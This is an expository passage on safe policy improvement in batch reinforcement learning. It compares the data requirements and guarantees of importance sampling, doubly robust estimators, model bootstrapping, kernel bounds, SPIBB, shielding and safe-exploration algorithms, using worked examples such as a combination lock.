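Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many trajectories a learner needs to find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. One policy, fixed in advance, collects all the data. If A is now the number of actions and S the number of states, the learner needs on the order of

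Aᵏ × ln(1/δ) / ε²

trajectories, where k is the smaller of S − 1 and the horizon T. This holds for any learning algorithm, with unlimited computing time.

The proof uses a stricter combination lock, a row of 20 states with two actions each. One action leads to the next state, and the other leads to a dead end. Only the correct action in the last state can earn a reward. A baseline that chooses uniformly at random gets all 20 choices right in one of every 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 trajectories on average. The learner needs about 3.1 million trajectories to have a 95% chance of seeing the rewarded sequence at least once.

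Seeing it once may not be enough, because the reward can be noisy. Xiao and colleagues consider two versions of the lock, in which the final reward averages either +2ε or −2ε. The best policy opens the lock in the first version, earning 2ε on average, and avoids it in the second, earning nothing. A policy that opens the lock less than half the time loses at least ε in the first version, and one that opens it at least half the time loses at least ε in the second. No policy is good enough in both versions, so the learner has to find out which one it faces.

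Only trajectories that reach the end provide any evidence, and each of these provides little when ε is small. If the noise in the final reward has a standard deviation of 1, a learner with m trajectories has an error probability in one of the two versions of at least

¼ × exp(−8mε² / Aᵀ).

To get this below δ, the number of trajectories m must exceed Aᵀ ln(1/(4δ)) / (8ε²). With A = 2 actions, T = 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, m must exceed about 21 million.

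A website with 300,000 visitors a day would log 3.1 million trajectories in under two weeks. A 30-step lock would require 3.2 billion trajectories for a 95% chance of at least one success, and the same website would need almost 30 years to log them. Most hospitals couldn't collect enough data even for the 20-step lock.

The lock is hard because the baseline so rarely reaches the states that matter. A learner that could choose its own actions would reach the reward within 21 attempts, because each failure identifies one wrong action that it never has to repeat. Earlier results, which Xiao and colleagues cite, imply that with a simulator that could start in any state, the number of samples needed would grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

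### A good baseline may collect poor data

In the worst case, a good baseline doesn't make the search easier. Xiao and colleagues prove that the exponential requirement remains even if the baseline is already within 2ε of the best policy and the learner wants only to halve that gap. In the lock, a baseline that never gets past the first state is within 2ε of the best policy simply because the total reward available is only 2ε. Being that close doesn't help the learner find the rest of the combination.

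They also prove that the uniform policy is the best collector in the worst case, when nobody knows in advance which actions lead to the reward. For example, a baseline might take its less common action one time in ten. If a lock required that action at every step, the baseline would open it once in 10²⁰ trajectories, compared with about once in a million for the uniform policy. If the lock required the common action every time, the same baseline would open it in 12% of its trajectories. A baseline that favours good actions can therefore be a far better collector than the uniform policy in a particular problem.

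People trust a baseline largely because it avoids actions they consider bad, and they would soon stop trusting a doctor who chose doses uniformly at random. But the log has the least evidence about the actions the baseline avoids.

A small amount of randomness only partly resolves this. With it, the log can support evaluating a few changes at a time, but not a completely rewritten policy. Suppose a program follows a fixed rule 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of two actions at random, so it takes the action the rule doesn't choose 5% of the time. A candidate policy that always departs from the rule at one step has a mean squared weight of 20. This rises to about 400 with two such steps and about 8,000 with three.

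### How much good coverage helps

The usual reply to these exponential results is that they describe baselines with very poor coverage. Theorists measure coverage with a number often written C*, which is roughly the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often that state-action pair appears in the baseline's data. The baseline therefore only has to cover the states and actions that the best policy uses.

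*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the minimum for problems with a finite list of states and discounted rewards. Finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of

S × C* / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

recorded steps. Here 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the horizon, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. Fitting a model of the environment to the log and planning cautiously with it achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, at every level of accuracy. If we rescale the total return to lie between 0 and 1, as elsewhere in this subject, the cube disappears and the requirement is proportional to S × C* / ((1 − γ)ε²). For a fixed C*, doubling the horizon then only doubles the number of steps to record.

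This is consistent with the combination lock. With a uniform baseline, C* itself grows exponentially with the number of steps, and is about a million for the 20-step lock. Xiao and colleagues make this criticism of the earlier coverage results, which don't explain how to choose a baseline that makes C* small. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) likewise treats coverage as a factor that multiplies the rest of the requirement. If the best policy requires something that the baseline never does, C* is infinite, and no amount of data guarantees consistent improvement without further assumptions.

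Nobody can calculate C* directly from a log, because it depends on the best policy, which is unknown. To rely on the polynomial rate, a user therefore has to argue from knowledge of the application that the baseline sometimes does most of what a good policy would do. This is plausible for records from many doctors with different habits, but less so for a log from a single program that has followed almost the same rule for years.

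Good experimental results are weaker evidence than they seem that learning from logs is easy. Xiao and colleagues found that promising results on the standard benchmarks almost always came from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Such data covers good behaviour well, which makes C* small, but they consider collecting data this way unrealistic.

The theory is also most complete for the simplest problems. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, report that researchers have only very recently settled the minimum data requirements for several major types of problem with a finite list of states, and that other types remain open. Most applications have too many states to list, so the learner must approximate the value of each action from features of the state. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation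 and Partial Coverage* (2026) constructs problems of this kind in which the data requirement can grow with the square root of the number of states, up to a cap, even though the baseline covers what the best policy does. The corridor example shows that good coverage can also be insufficient when states are hidden.

### Certifying a small improvement

Xiao and colleagues' lower limit on data applies to a learner that must find a near-best policy in every possible problem. A safe learner in the 2015 sense has an easier task, because it needs to find only one policy that meets the performance floor, and it may return "No Solution Found" instead. On the combination lock, it would keep the baseline and miss the reward, but performance would not fall.

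The amount of baseline data needed depends on how much the candidate policy differs from the baseline. In the original 20-step example, the baseline's expected return is 0.5, and a candidate's expected return equals its probability of picking B. The table shows how many trajectories are needed for the candidate's gain to equal 1.65 standard errors of the importance-sampling estimate, which is the margin in a 95% t-test.

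| Candidate's probability of B | Mean squared weight | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.01 | 680 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 190 |
| 0.7 | 19 | 920 |
| 0.8 | 470 | 12,500 |
| 0.9 | 19,800 | 330,000 |
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 11 million |

Going from 0.6 to the best policy, which always picks B, multiplies the data required by almost 60,000. These sizes are approximate minimums, at which the candidate would pass only about half the time. The strict bound from Theorem 1 needs considerably more data. The bell-curve assumption is also unreliable in the lower rows, where a few huge weights dominate the estimate.

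Some larger changes take less data to certify than the smallest one, because the smallest change's gain is small compared with the ordinary variation in returns. Comparing the candidate with the baseline on the same trajectories, as Sawarni and colleagues do for single decisions, removes most of that variation. The change in the first row would then need only about 60 trajectories.

Jiang and Li also found that importance sampling favored small changes when they used it to choose policies for the mountain car task. Their learner could not accept policies that differed greatly from a random baseline, even though most of the proposed policies were good. It therefore improved much less than a learner with the same data and a more accurate estimator.

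## Can other methods give the same assurance from less data?

Several methods need much less data than importance sampling because they assume more about the environment, but most give only an approximate guarantee. Most of the reduction comes from learning how the environment behaves, which importance sampling does not do.

### Correcting a learned value function

The *doubly robust* estimator predicts the candidate's return and uses importance weights only to correct the prediction's errors. The prediction comes from a *value function*, Q̂(s, a), which estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the candidate. Averaging Q̂ over the candidate's action probabilities gives V̂(s), the predicted value of the state.

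Jiang and Li extended the single-decision version to sequences by working backwards from the last step:

D_t = V̂(s_t) + u_t × (r_t + γD_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)).

Here u_t is the candidate's probability of the recorded action divided by the baseline's, and D_{T+1} is 0. The analyst computes D₁ for each trajectory and averages the results.

The average is unbiased even if Q̂ is badly wrong. When the baseline chooses the actions, u_t × Q̂(s_t, a_t) equals V̂(s_t) on average, so the last term cancels what the prediction adds in the first. This cancellation fails unless the analyst fits Q̂ to trajectories not used in the average. Setting Q̂ to zero everywhere gives ordinary per-decision importance sampling.

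In the earlier two-step example, each B earns 0.5 points and the candidate's expected return is 0.9. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that each B earns 0.4 points. Used alone, the model would estimate the return at 0.72.

| Trajectory | Per-decision importance sampling | Doubly robust, with the wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 0.72 |
| A, B | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| B, A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B, B | 2.52 | 1.22 |

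Both columns average 0.9, but the variance falls from 0.99 to 0.04. With a perfect Q̂, all four values would be 0.9.

The example favors the method because its only noise comes from the baseline's choice of actions, which is the only noise a good value function removes. Large weights still multiply any randomness in the rewards and in the environment's responses. Jiang and Li show that with a perfect Q̂, the variance equals their lower limit for unbiased estimators when every history is treated as a separate state. In the 20-step problem with a random final reward, that variance is still too high to judge the bold candidate from 1,000 trajectories.

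The estimator also lacks two properties that the 2015 bound relies on. First, its values can be negative, because a large weight may multiply an overprediction, and cutting off large values gives a valid bound only if the values have a known lower limit. Second, if the candidate takes an action that the baseline never takes, the guess for that action stays in V̂ and no data can correct it. Ordinary importance sampling then underestimates on average, while the doubly robust estimate errs in the same direction as the guess. An exact bound is still possible when the baseline covers the candidate's actions, since the trajectories are independent and the estimate is unbiased. Jiang and Li, however, consider strict intervals too pessimistic and use a bell-curve approximation.

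In tests on a 100-step version of mountain car, with a random baseline and 5,000 trajectories, the estimator was more accurate than both ordinary and weighted per-decision sampling for all four candidates, even though it used part of the log to fit Q̂. It was usually more accurate even with a constant guess for Q̂. In a sailing problem, weighted sampling did just as well for two of the four candidates. To avoid wasting data, the analyst can fit Q̂ on one half of the log and apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. This average is also unbiased, but the two halves' results are not independent, so a strict bound would have to treat each half separately.

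### Jiang and Li's test of safe improvement

Jiang and Li then used the estimator in a safe learner for mountain car. The learner split the log in four ways. Each time, it fitted a model to one part, found the best policy in that model, and mixed this policy with the random baseline in ten proportions. It scored each of the 40 candidates on the rest of the log as the estimated return minus C standard errors. It returned the candidate with the highest score, or kept the baseline if no score exceeded the baseline's return. The doubly robust version took Q̂ from the model that had produced the candidate, so it needed no extra data.

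The doubly robust learner improved far more than the one with importance sampling, which rejected large changes. But nearly all the candidate policies were good, so a learner that ignored safety would also have done well. Both learners got their best results with C = 0, which means no safety margin.

Jiang and Li therefore repeated the experiment with candidates designed to minimise the return. Both learners accepted more bad policies as C got smaller. For the same C, the doubly robust learner was about as safe as the importance sampling learner, and possibly safer with 5,000 trajectories. This result is good evidence that the doubly robust estimator can replace importance sampling without making an approximate test worse. The experiment doesn't establish a particular error rate, because the learner picks the best of 40 scores and each score relies on a bell-curve approximation. A value of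 C that gives a 5% error rate for one candidate could give a much higher rate for the whole procedure.

### Thomas and Brunskill's extension

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, accept a small bias in exchange for less variance. Their weighted doubly robust estimator replaces each importance weight with the trajectory's share of the total weight at that step. If h_t is this share, the estimate is the sum, over all trajectories and steps, of

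γᵗ⁻¹ × [h_t × (r_t − Q̂(s_t, a_t)) + h_{t−1} × V̂(s_t)],

where h₀ is 1/n. As with weighted importance sampling, the shares add up to 1, so one enormous weight can't blow up the estimate.

They also introduced MAGIC, which blends this estimator with a purely model-based prediction, in proportions chosen to minimise the mean squared error. In their simulations, MAGIC often had errors orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods. Both estimators converge to the true value as data accumulates. However, a low mean squared error does not ensure a low chance of approving a bad policy, because a small upward bias hardly affects the mean squared error but can lift a bad policy's estimate above the floor. To get a lower bound, a user has to add something like the bootstrap, which gives only an approximate guarantee.

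### One ratio of state visits

The doubly robust estimator still multiplies the action ratios together. Qiang Liu and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2018, and Yu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, list several later estimators of the same kind. These estimators weight each reward by how often the candidate would be in that situation, relative to the baseline. In a version for a fixed horizon, a trajectory contributes the sum over its steps of

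γᵗ⁻¹ × [d_c(s_t) / d_b(s_t)] × u_t × r_t,

where d_c(s_t) and d_b(s_t) are the probabilities that the candidate and the baseline are in state s_t at step t. The expected reward at a step depends only on where the policy is and what it does there. How it got there doesn't matter, so the earlier action ratios can go.

Using state ratios can greatly reduce the data needed. In the 20-step example, if each B earns a twentieth of a point and the state never changes, the state ratio is always 1 and the weight on each reward is 1.8 or 0.2. With 1,000 trajectories, the standard error for the bold candidate is then about 0.006, compared with 4.4 for ordinary importance sampling.

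For a finite set of states, *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* gives the variance of the most efficient estimator when the log is large. This variance is 1/n times a sum over steps, where each step contributes its squared visit ratio times the variance of what happens next. Because these contributions are added rather than multiplied, the data requirement grows at most in proportion to the horizon if the mean squared ratio stays below some limit at every step and returns lie between 0 and 1.

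The estimator saves data only by treating different histories that end in the same state as equivalent. This depends on the state being *Markov*, meaning that it contains everything about the past that affects the future. If every history counted as a separate state, only one sequence of actions could lead to each state, and the ratio of visits would equal the full product of action ratios.

An estimator that treats different histories as the same state can be badly wrong. Suppose that a two-step trajectory earns 1 point only if the actions are A and then B, and that the recorded state doesn't show the first action. A baseline that picks A or B with equal probability earns 0.25 on average. A candidate that picks B with probability 0.9 at each step earns only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Because the recorded state at the second step is the same for everyone, the estimator uses only the ratio of the two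 policies' probabilities for the last action, 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and gives 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.45. The candidate looks almost twice as good as the baseline when it is much worse, and more data won't help. Importance sampling multiplies the ratios for both steps, which gives a weight of 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 and the correct value of 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09.

An advertiser could easily make this mistake if the 31 numbers describing a visitor don't include how many times the visitor has already seen an advertisement. Doctors' records probably have more such gaps.

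Good coverage also matters. On the 20-step combination lock with a random baseline, the visit ratio is itself about a million, so using it saves no data.

The analyst also doesn't know the visit ratios, which depend on the environment, and has to estimate them from the log. Feng, Ren and colleagues, including Liu, point out in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) that this step adds bias. An ordinary concentration inequality doesn't account for that bias, so applying one to the estimated weights doesn't give an exact guarantee.

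### Bootstrapping a learned model

Another approach is to learn a model of the environment from the log and run the candidate in it. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, turn this into a lower confidence bound:

1. Draw n trajectories at random from the log, with replacement.
2. Fit a model to them, simulate the candidate in it, and record the average return.
3. Repeat this B times, sort the results, and take the one at position δB from the bottom.

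The method needs less data because a model can join the start of one trajectory to the end of another, so it can evaluate a path that never appears in full in the log. On two test problems, Hanna and colleagues found it far more data-efficient than methods based on importance sampling.

They name two ways the model introduces bias. The first occurs when the log has no record of some action in some state, so the model's prediction there is a guess. A cautious guess keeps this bias from inflating the bound, and the bias shrinks as the log grows. The second is more serious because the estimate converges to a wrong value if the true environment isn't among the models the learner can represent.

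The bootstrap can't detect this second error, because every resampled model shares it. In the example with the hidden first action, a model that uses only the recorded state would predict a return of 0.45, although the true value is 0.09. The 95% lower bound would be about 0.42 with 1,000 trajectories and about 0.447 with 100,000, so more data would only tighten the bound around the wrong value.

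Hanna and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the bias:

|estimated return − true return| ≤ 2L × r_max × √(2K),

where L is the horizon, r_max is the largest reward and K measures how much the model's trajectories under the candidate differ from real ones. (K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Calculating it exactly would require knowing the true environment, but analysts can approximate it from the model's prediction error on the recorded transitions.) They say that the limit is too loose to subtract from the bound in practice. Suppose that over 20 steps, with total returns between 0 and 1, the model puts the chance of some event at 52% at every step when the true chance is 50%. The limit on the bias is then already 0.36.

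They call the resulting bounds semi-safe. For cases where the model may be wrong, they instead bootstrap Thomas and Brunskill's weighted doubly robust estimator. It converges to the true value even with a bad model, but has higher variance when the importance weights are large.

The 2026 paper on tabular problems, which have a finite list of states and actions, fits its model by counting. If the log contains an action in a state 40 times and 10 of those led to state s′, the model gives s′ a probability of 0.25. The method then simulates a fresh log of n trajectories by running the baseline in this model, estimates the candidate's return from the simulated log, and records the difference between this estimate and the one from the real log. Repeating this many times shows how large the error tends to be. Because the method needs only counts, it also works with incomplete trajectories, which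 ordinary importance sampling can't use.

Its proof applies only as the log grows without limit, and it requires the baseline to reach every state and action that the candidate would reach at the same step. One test used a grid beside a cliff, where the agent loses 1 point for each move and 50 for a fall. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the candidate's true return over 100 repetitions. The comparison method resamples whole trajectories from the real log and fits the same kind of model to them.

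| Trajectories | Coverage, simulated logs | Width | Coverage, resampled trajectories | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 687 | 93% | 944 |
| 100 | 86% | 96 | 99% | 67 |
| 200 | 88% | 5.6 | 94% | 5.6 |
| 500 | 95% | 3.5 | 93% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 2.5 | 94% | 2.5 |

With up to 200 trajectories, the new method's intervals missed the true value much too often, and the older bootstrap was the better choice. The new method did better on an easier problem with two states and ten steps, where its intervals with 50 trajectories were 28% narrower at nearly the same coverage (89% against 91%). The coverage figures combine misses at both ends of the interval, so they don't show how often the lower end was too high, which is the error that matters for a safety test.

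### Bounds from all plausible value functions

Feng and colleagues start with a large set of value functions, discard those inconsistent with the logged data, and take the lowest predicted return for the candidate policy among those that remain. Their method uses neither importance weights nor resampling.

To judge whether the log contradicts a value function Q, they use the Bellman equation, which requires the value of an action to equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, on average. For recorded step i, the discrepancy is

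e_i = r_i + γV(s′_i) − Q(s_i, a_i),

where s′_i is the next state. A simple test would average the squared discrepancies, but this would penalise even the correct Q for ordinary luck in the rewards and transitions. Feng and colleagues instead average e_i × K(x_i, x_j) × e_j over all pairs of steps. K is a *kernel*, a number that is near 1 when two state-action pairs x_i and x_j are similar and near 0 when they are very different. Luck at one step is as likely to be good as bad relative to luck at another, so it mostly cancels, while a systematic error in Q affects similar steps in the same direction.

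The true value function passes this test with probability at least 1 − δ. Error in the starting states adds up to another δ to the probability of failure, so the lower bound is valid with probability at least 1 − 2δ for a log of any size. The method doesn't need the baseline's action probabilities, and its margin depends on the discount factor instead of a product of weights.

The guarantee is exact only if the true value function belongs to the chosen set. A larger set makes this more likely but gives a wider interval. Unlike with a model bootstrap, a user with enough data may discover that the set was badly chosen, because no function in it passes the test. The user would get no such warning about the hidden first action, because a wrong value function fits the recorded states perfectly well.

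In tests on two control problems with 20 episodes and δ = 0.1, the intervals covered the true return and narrowed as data accumulated, though the theorem guarantees only 80% confidence at that δ. The intervals were tightest with few features, which define a small set of functions. They changed little when the baseline became more random, which suggests that much of their tightness came from assumptions about the shape of the value function.

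The general formula for the test's threshold is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards between 0 and 1, and a kernel that never exceeds 1, a value function that is zero everywhere passes the test until the log has at least 31 million steps. Until then, the lower bound can't rise above zero. The tight intervals from about 20 episodes must be due largely to the small set of functions or to a less strict threshold.

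### SPIBB: copying the baseline where data is scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) restricts how the new policy can differ from the baseline, instead of testing the policy afterwards. Its method, SPIBB, estimates a model from counts in the log and then looks for the best policy in that model under one constraint. If the log contains an action in a state fewer than a threshold of N∧ times, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability in that state goes to the best action among those recorded at least N∧ times.

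Laroche and colleagues give an example with four actions in one state, where the log has too few records of the first and the last:

| Action | Estimated value | Enough records? | Baseline | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimate, but SPIBB doesn't take it more often than the baseline does, because the data contain too few examples of it. The looser variant is also allowed to take a poorly recorded action less often than the baseline does. It has no proven guarantee, but it did better in most of the tests.

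SPIBB's guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = [4V_max / (1 − γ)] × √((2/N∧) × ln(2SA × 2ˢ / δ)) − G.

V_max is the largest possible return, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and G is the improvement that the fitted model predicts. The guarantee holds for a log of any size if there are finitely many states, the state is Markov and the baseline collected the data. For a fixed V_max, ζ grows only in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Laroche and colleagues contrast this with the exponential growth for importance sampling.

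However, the constants make the guarantee useless in practice, so the case for SPIBB has to rest on its experiments. The first SPIBB test problem has 25 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and no return can exceed 1. With N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.1, the first term of ζ is about 126. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the return won't fall by more than about 125, but it can't fall by more than 1 anyway. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 32 million records of each action in each state.

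Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB in a 25-state gridworld where the baseline's expected return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. They generated 100,000 logs of each size, trained a policy on each, and looked at both the average result and the average of the worst 1%. Even in the worst 1%, SPIBB matched or beat the baseline, except that it fell slightly below with a low N∧ and only ten trajectories. A learner that treated its model as correct improved on the baseline on average, but it fairly often learned a catastrophic policy, sometimes even from a large log. This happened because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the log contained them only once or twice, and a lucky outcome made them look excellent.

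On randomly generated problems with a nearly optimal baseline, only SPIBB and its variant avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. The 2015 experiments largely left out this hard case. With a poor baseline, SPIBB was too cautious on small logs, and the simple learner was safe and performed better on average.

Laroche and colleagues also tried a neural-network version of SPIBB on a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds. This version replaces the counts with a measure of how many recorded states lie nearby, and no theorem covers it. It beat the baseline on average when N∧ was at least 1, and in the worst 10% of runs when N∧ was at least 8. An ordinary neural-network learner did worse than the baseline on average.

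### How the 2015 method fared in the comparison

Laroche and colleagues included the 2015 method in their gridworld tests, and SPIBB outperformed it. But they ran the method with δ = 0.9, a confidence level of only 10%, so it barely tested whether a new policy was safe. They chose that δ because it worked best in their search, and they used the t-test because they found the strict bound too conservative and the bootstrap too slow.

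At that setting, the t-test formula puts the "lower bound" about 1.28 standard errors *above* the estimate, so greater uncertainty raises the bound instead of lowering it. The learner also computed this bound for a range of mixtures of one new policy with the baseline and returned the mixture with the highest bound, which makes errors more likely. The learner was still nearly safe in the gridworld. With δ = 1, it had the highest average return but was very unsafe on small logs.

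The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the 2015 method at its usual 95% confidence. At that level, the method would presumably have kept the baseline much more often, making it safer but lowering its average return. The researchers chose δ to get good results from the 2015 method, so their conclusion that SPIBB learns more from a small log is probably right. They also replaced importance sampling with the doubly robust estimator and found almost no difference in the gridworld, so the estimator's advantage in Jiang and Li's test doesn't hold in every setting.

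A user can combine the two methods by using SPIBB to propose a policy from one part of the log and the 2015 test to check it on the rest. If the policy passes, the guarantee no longer depends on SPIBB's assumptions about the state.

### Adding a shield

SPIBB copies the baseline's mistakes along with its good habits wherever data is scarce. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by combining it with a *shield*, which forbids actions that are too likely to lead to disaster. The user has to list the unsafe states and the target states, and say which transitions are possible. The method then works out from the log how likely each transition is, with a margin of

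√(ln(2/δ′) / (2N))

on either side, where N is the number of records of that action in that state and δ′ is the permitted error divided by the number of possible transitions. For each action, it computes the lowest probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state that is consistent with these margins. It forbids the action if that probability isn't above 1 − θ. The shield applies to the baseline too, so SPIBB can no longer copy a forbidden action.

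With probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted action is safe in the sense that some policy could still keep the risk of disaster at or below θ after that action. The learned policy may not be that policy, and the shield does not count risks already taken, so the total risk over a trajectory can exceed θ. The guarantee of improvement is also relative to the shielded baseline, not the original one.

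The margins are wide when the log is small. With 800 possible transitions, an overall error probability of 0.1 and 100 records of an action, the margin is 0.22 on either side. If no action in a state qualifies, the method allows the actions closest to the threshold, and the guarantee no longer holds for that state.

The experiments covered four problems, with 1,000 runs each and θ between 0.01 and 0.2. The shield helped most when the log was small, and with large logs the shielded and unshielded versions performed about the same. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every log size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The margins are widest for small logs, so much of the benefit probably comes from the information the user supplied about unsafe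 states and possible transitions. Supplying this information is a sensible way to save data when the user has it.

### A network trained on synthetic problems

InCOPE, a neural network developed by Yu and colleagues, gets its assumptions from training. They randomly generated thousands of small decision problems, each with a log from some baseline policy and the exact expected return of some candidate policy, and trained the network to predict the return from the log. It then estimates the return for a new problem in one pass, without further training. In tests on grids, tumour treatment, vehicle dispatch and simulated sepsis care, it improved on standard estimators when the log was small and the two policies differed substantially.

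The network outputs a single number, not a calibrated interval. Because it is trained to minimise squared error, it ideally learns the average return of all the synthetic candidates that could have produced similar data. That average is the best estimate only if the new problem resembles the training problems. With little data, the estimate stays close to the typical return, which helps accuracy but is bad for a safety test because an unusually harmful candidate would look ordinary. Training the network to predict a low percentile instead would give a kind of lower bound, but its error rate would be correct only on average over problems like the synthetic ones, whereas the 2015 guarantee holds for the particular website or hospital in question.

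### The methods compared

| Method | What it assumes | Guarantee | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 strict bound | Known baseline probabilities; returns of at least 0 | Exact | Grows exponentially with the horizon, unless the candidate stays close to the baseline |
| Doubly robust | Known baseline probabilities that cover the candidate's actions | Exact bounds possible; approximate in practice | Much less if action choice causes most of the noise; still exponential in the worst case |
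| Weighted doubly robust, MAGIC | As above, with a small bias | Approximate | Often far less than importance sampling |
| State-visit ratios | Markov state; good coverage; accurate ratios | Approximate | Grows roughly in proportion to the horizon |
| Model bootstrap | An accurate model; good coverage | Approximate | Small if the model is right, but about 500 trajectories for correct coverage in the cliff test |
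| Kernel bound | True value function in the chosen set | Exact under that assumption | No exponential growth, but very large with the general threshold |
| SPIBB | Finite list of Markov states; baseline collected the data | Exact, but permits a loss of ζ | Millions of records per action for a useful ζ; tens of trajectories in tests |
| Shielded SPIBB | As above, with known unsafe states and possible transitions | Exact for the safety of permitted actions | Hundreds of records per action for narrow margins |
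| InCOPE | New problem resembles the synthetic ones | None | Very little |

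## How can the learner try actions that the baseline rarely takes?

The learner can run a new policy that takes these actions more often, once that policy has passed a safety test. It can also try these actions in a small share of its decisions and rely on the rest to make up any loss.

Running only the baseline adds no new risk, but it provides little data on actions the baseline rarely takes. If the baseline takes an action in 1% of decisions, a log of 1,000 single decisions contains about ten examples of it. For a candidate that always takes that action, each example has an importance weight of 100. If the baseline never takes the action, the support condition fails and a longer log doesn't help. Choosing actions uniformly at random gives the best worst-case results for data collection, but it is rarely acceptable.

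A safe learner can gradually take a rare action more often. Suppose the baseline takes the action 1% of the time, and the learner deploys a policy that has passed the test and takes it 5% of the time. The next 1,000 decisions will include about 50 examples of the action, and the weights for a candidate that always takes it will fall from 100 to 20. Daedalus benefits from this effect.

### Does this count as safe exploration?

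*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines safe exploration as respecting safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. A learner that runs only the baseline and policies that have passed the test meets this definition, up to the permitted error probability, if the constraint is a minimum expected return. It doesn't meet the definition if the constraint is that a robot must never fall over, because the robot can still fall occasionally under a policy with a good average return.

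*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) cites *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) twice in its section on safe exploration. The passage on risk-sensitive criteria fairly summarizes the work as making a policy update that is good with high probability. The passage on "bounded exploration" describes it as limiting the probability of a huge negative reward, which isn't quite right, because the 2015 bound is on the average return.

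In *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, Niekum uses "monotonic safety" for an advertising policy that always improves with high probability, and "safe exploration" for a walking robot that tries new gaits without falling. This distinction seems more useful here because the 2015 method makes it safer to change policies but doesn't help the learner decide which policies would produce the most informative data.

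### The Safe Exploration Algorithm

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, study single decisions, such as how a search engine should order its results. The ordered list is the action and the user's clicks are the reward. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) starts with the baseline deployed and trains a second policy in the background. In each round, it does the following:

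1. Run the deployed policy, and record its action, that action's probability and the reward.
2. Adjust the policy in training towards actions that earned rewards, weighting each reward by one over the action's probability.
3. Use the whole log to compute a lower confidence bound for the policy in training and an upper one for the deployed policy.
4. Deploy the policy in training if its lower bound is at least as high as the deployed policy's upper bound.

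For example, suppose the estimates are 0.50 for the deployed policy and 0.55 for the new one, each with a margin of 0.04. The new policy's lower bound is 0.51, which is below the deployed policy's upper bound of 0.54, so SEA keeps the deployed policy. When more data has reduced both margins to 0.02, the new policy's lower bound of 0.53 is above the deployed policy's upper bound of 0.52, and SEA switches. From then on, the log contains the new policy's actions, including some that the baseline rarely took.

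SEA deploys a new policy only when the lower bound on its value is at least the upper bound on the old policy's value. If both bounds are correct, the new policy is at least as good as the old one. Each bound fails with probability at most δ, so SEA deploys a worse policy with probability at most 2δ. Jagerman and colleagues set δ to 0.05, which gives 90% confidence.

This proof has two gaps. SEA trains the new policy on the same log that it uses to compute the bounds, but the 2015 inequality requires a policy chosen independently of the test data. The 90% confidence also applies only to a single round, not to a whole run, and SEA repeats the comparison every round, up to ten million times in the experiments.

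In experiments with simulated users on three document-ranking datasets and three classification datasets, SEA never performed worse than the baseline. The table gives some of the ranking results on held-out queries, scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the most relevant documents are near the top. The offline learner never deploys its policy during training, and the online learner explores without a safety check.

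| Dataset and clicks | Offline learner | Online learner | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSLR-WEB10K, perfect clicks | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| MSLR-WEB10K, near-random clicks | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Istella-s, near-random clicks | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

In the near-random click setting, users clicked on 40% of the irrelevant documents they looked at and 60% of the most relevant ones. SEA never found enough evidence to switch. Staying with the baseline protected users on Istella-s, where the online learner did worse, but missed a large improvement on MSLR-WEB10K.

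Jagerman and colleagues also tested a version without confidence margins, which switches whenever the new policy's estimate is higher. It never performed worse than the baseline either, and it often learned faster. On a set of newsgroup messages with perfect feedback, it had labelled 1,936 more messages correctly than the baseline after 10,000 rounds, compared with 1,083 more for SEA. The margins therefore often slowed learning and had no visible benefit. However, as in the 2015 experiments, the test was easy because the researchers deliberately used weak baselines, trained on 1% or less of the training data.

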